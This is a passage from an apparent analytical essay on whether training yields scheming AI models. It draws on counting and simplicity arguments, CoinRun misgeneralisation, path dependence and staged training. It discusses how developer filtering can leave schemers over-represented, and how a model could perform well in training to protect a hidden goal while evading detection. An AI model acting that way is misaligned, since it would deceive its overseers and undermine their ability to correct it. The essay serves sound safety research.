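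Carlsmith gives a reason to think that g is small. Any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, whatever its goal. A schemer therefore saves only the work of connecting one of those concepts to its motivation. He guesses that the burden of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs this saving, and he expects that burden to grow if training puts the model under time pressure.

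Belrose and Pope also object from a deflationary view of goals, on which a goal is only a way of describing behaviour. On this view, it makes no sense to imagine training picking a goal from a large collection and inserting it into the network. They illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at black dots catch the same food, so natural selection cannot favour either. Belrose and Pope reply that it doesn't have to, because selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that the same is true of training. This is reasonable for situations that resemble training, but less reassuring for a system that its developers intend to use in new ones, where the difference between flies and black dots may matter.

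Carlsmith replied to the essay that the success of deep learning shows that training favours some solutions over others, but not that it disfavours schemers. To conclude that it does, one would have to identify the property that makes networks generalise and show that schemers lack it. Schemers are not an obvious case of overfitting, since they pursue the same goal during and after training. If the property is simplicity, the dispute is again about g and s.

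In the same discussion, one commenter pointed out that putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of CoinRun levels was enough to make the agent pursue coins, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Another replied that, under any plausible estimate of what networks tend to learn, unwanted generalisations still vastly outweigh wanted ones. The first then asked why, in that case, image classifiers and chat assistants work. The CoinRun result is evidence that the number of conceivable rival rules does not matter much by itself. But one rival, going to the end of the level, was easy enough to learn that the agent learned it until the data ruled it out, and goal misgeneralisation requires only one such rival.

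*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the general counting argument conditional on there being no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A count is therefore a provisional estimate for someone who knows nothing about the learner's preferences, and evidence about those preferences should replace it.

### What small models can test

Experiments on small models contradict the assumption that every solution is equally likely. Of the networks trained on overlapping group tables, far more completed S4 than its rival. Most completed neither, which suggests that a short list of alternatives may leave out the most common result. A capable system might similarly end up with a motivation that is not purely any of the three kinds.

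The claim that unused reasoning atrophies can also be tested. A schemer's reasoning is conditional ("perform well if it serves my goal"), and the condition always holds in training. Xu, Westover and colleagues' experiments with flags had a similar structure. Their model often stopped responding to a flag that never varied, as the atrophy argument predicts, but not under every training setting. The model also had no goal that depended on keeping the rule. The experiments make atrophy plausible, but they do not show whether a schemer's reasoning would disappear or how fast.

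Experiments on small networks cannot test the counting argument's central premise, that many different long-term goals would lead to good performance in training. This premise holds only for a system that can work out how performing well serves its goal, which, as one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted, is far beyond the CoinRun agents. The agents' choice between coins and walls therefore provides little evidence about a choice between aligned objectives and schemers' objectives, even though both are choices between solutions that fit the data.

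### A system that understands its training

In a small agent, the ambiguity usually comes from a gap in the training data, which developers can close, for example by moving the coin. Hubinger expects sufficiently varied training to eventually remove simple rivals to the intended objective. But if a model aims at reward and knows what training rewards, it will do the rewarded thing in every training situation, including any that developers add later. If the reward correctly reflects the intended objective, no training example can then separate the model's objective from the intended one, so the two remain ambiguous in terms of Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1.

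It may matter when a model gains this understanding. Carlsmith argues that before then, training works against long-term goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward in the current episode. Afterwards, the same goals can motivate good performance, and training no longer works against them. They could have survived from before, or training could produce them later because they improve performance. The second route is harder, because training changes the weights in small steps and each step would have to raise the reward.

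Carlsmith also describes a complication for schemers that he credits to Katja Grace. A model that performs well for the sake of a long-term goal behaves the same in training whatever that goal is. Training then puts no direct pressure on the goal's content, and other influences, such as weight decay, could gradually change it. Good performance is therefore a less dependable way for the model to protect its goal, and a developer could not infer the goal from what training rewarded.

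### Many stages of training

The simplicity and counting arguments are easier to apply if the path of training makes little difference. Hubinger considers two cases. If path dependence is low, training finds much the same simple solution every time. If it is high, the result depends on which changes improve performance most at each step and on how many steps a solution requires. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

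His evidence for low path dependence included grokking, because networks that grok a single group table all reach exactly the same answers. But when networks were trained identically on two overlapping tables, their results differed. His evidence for high path dependence included McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, whose results on disambiguating tests varied widely. The later experiments with staged training are also evidence for high path dependence, at least in fine-tuning. Documents about the Charter or Coin largely determined how the bigger models interpreted the same ambiguous assignments, and Brown and Young's agents kept values from an earlier target.

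Developers now train language models in many stages, and each stage contributes to the implicit prior for the next. Developers therefore have some influence over which motivation a model learns when several would perform equally well in training, for example through the documents they train it on before reinforcement learning. An early objective could also persist because later training never pushes against it, as in Hubinger's sticky goals. But small amounts of contrary data undid much of the documents' effect, so good early training offers limited protection if a later reward is flawed.

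### Developers as part of the selection

The CoinRun agent's reward came from a fixed program. Developers of a commercial system also look at how it behaves, and discard it or train it further if they dislike what they see. Their decisions are part of the selection process, so a motivation has to survive them as well as earn reward.

Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 60 have the intended motivation, 30 are reward-seekers and 10 are schemers. They detect 90% of the reward-seekers and 10% of the schemers, and discard every model they catch. That leaves 60 models with the intended motivation, 3 reward-seekers and 9 schemers. The filter has helped, since the share of models with an unintended motivation has fallen from 40% to 17%. But schemers now make up three-quarters of the models with an unintended motivation, up from one quarter.

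Discarding a model is expensive, so developers may prefer to train it until the bad signs disappear. Redwood Research warns that this could replace a noticeable fitness-seeker with one that is harder to notice, or with a schemer. In the example, the 27 reward-seekers the developers caught would stay in the population after this further training, some with the intended motivation and some with a different unintended one. The proportion again depends on the implicit priors, and no experiment has measured it in a system of this kind.

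### Tests and training records

A test that resembles the training data, however large, cannot show which objective a model has learnt, because both objectives lead to the same behaviour on it. Adding more training data that fits both objectives cannot determine which one the model learns, for the same reason. Developers need tests on which the two objectives lead to different behaviour, and these may be hard to construct for a model that understands its training.

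The training history can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose two coding agents do equally well on tasks with correct tests, so a developer who sees only their scores has no reason to treat them differently. One had correct tests throughout its training, while 5% of the other's training tasks rewarded special-casing. In the earlier calculation, the probability of the intended motivation was 99% for the first agent and 40% for the second.

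Liu and colleagues found such a difference. Among their models that favoured Democratic answers, which side a model had started on strongly affected how easily further fine-tuning reversed those answers.

A useful record would therefore include the order of the training stages, the documents the model read, the share of tasks with a faulty reward and any behaviour that developers trained away. Saved copies of the model from intermediate stages would also help, because it may be hard to tell from the final model when the outcome became fixed. In the group-table experiment, this happened well before it showed in the networks' answers.
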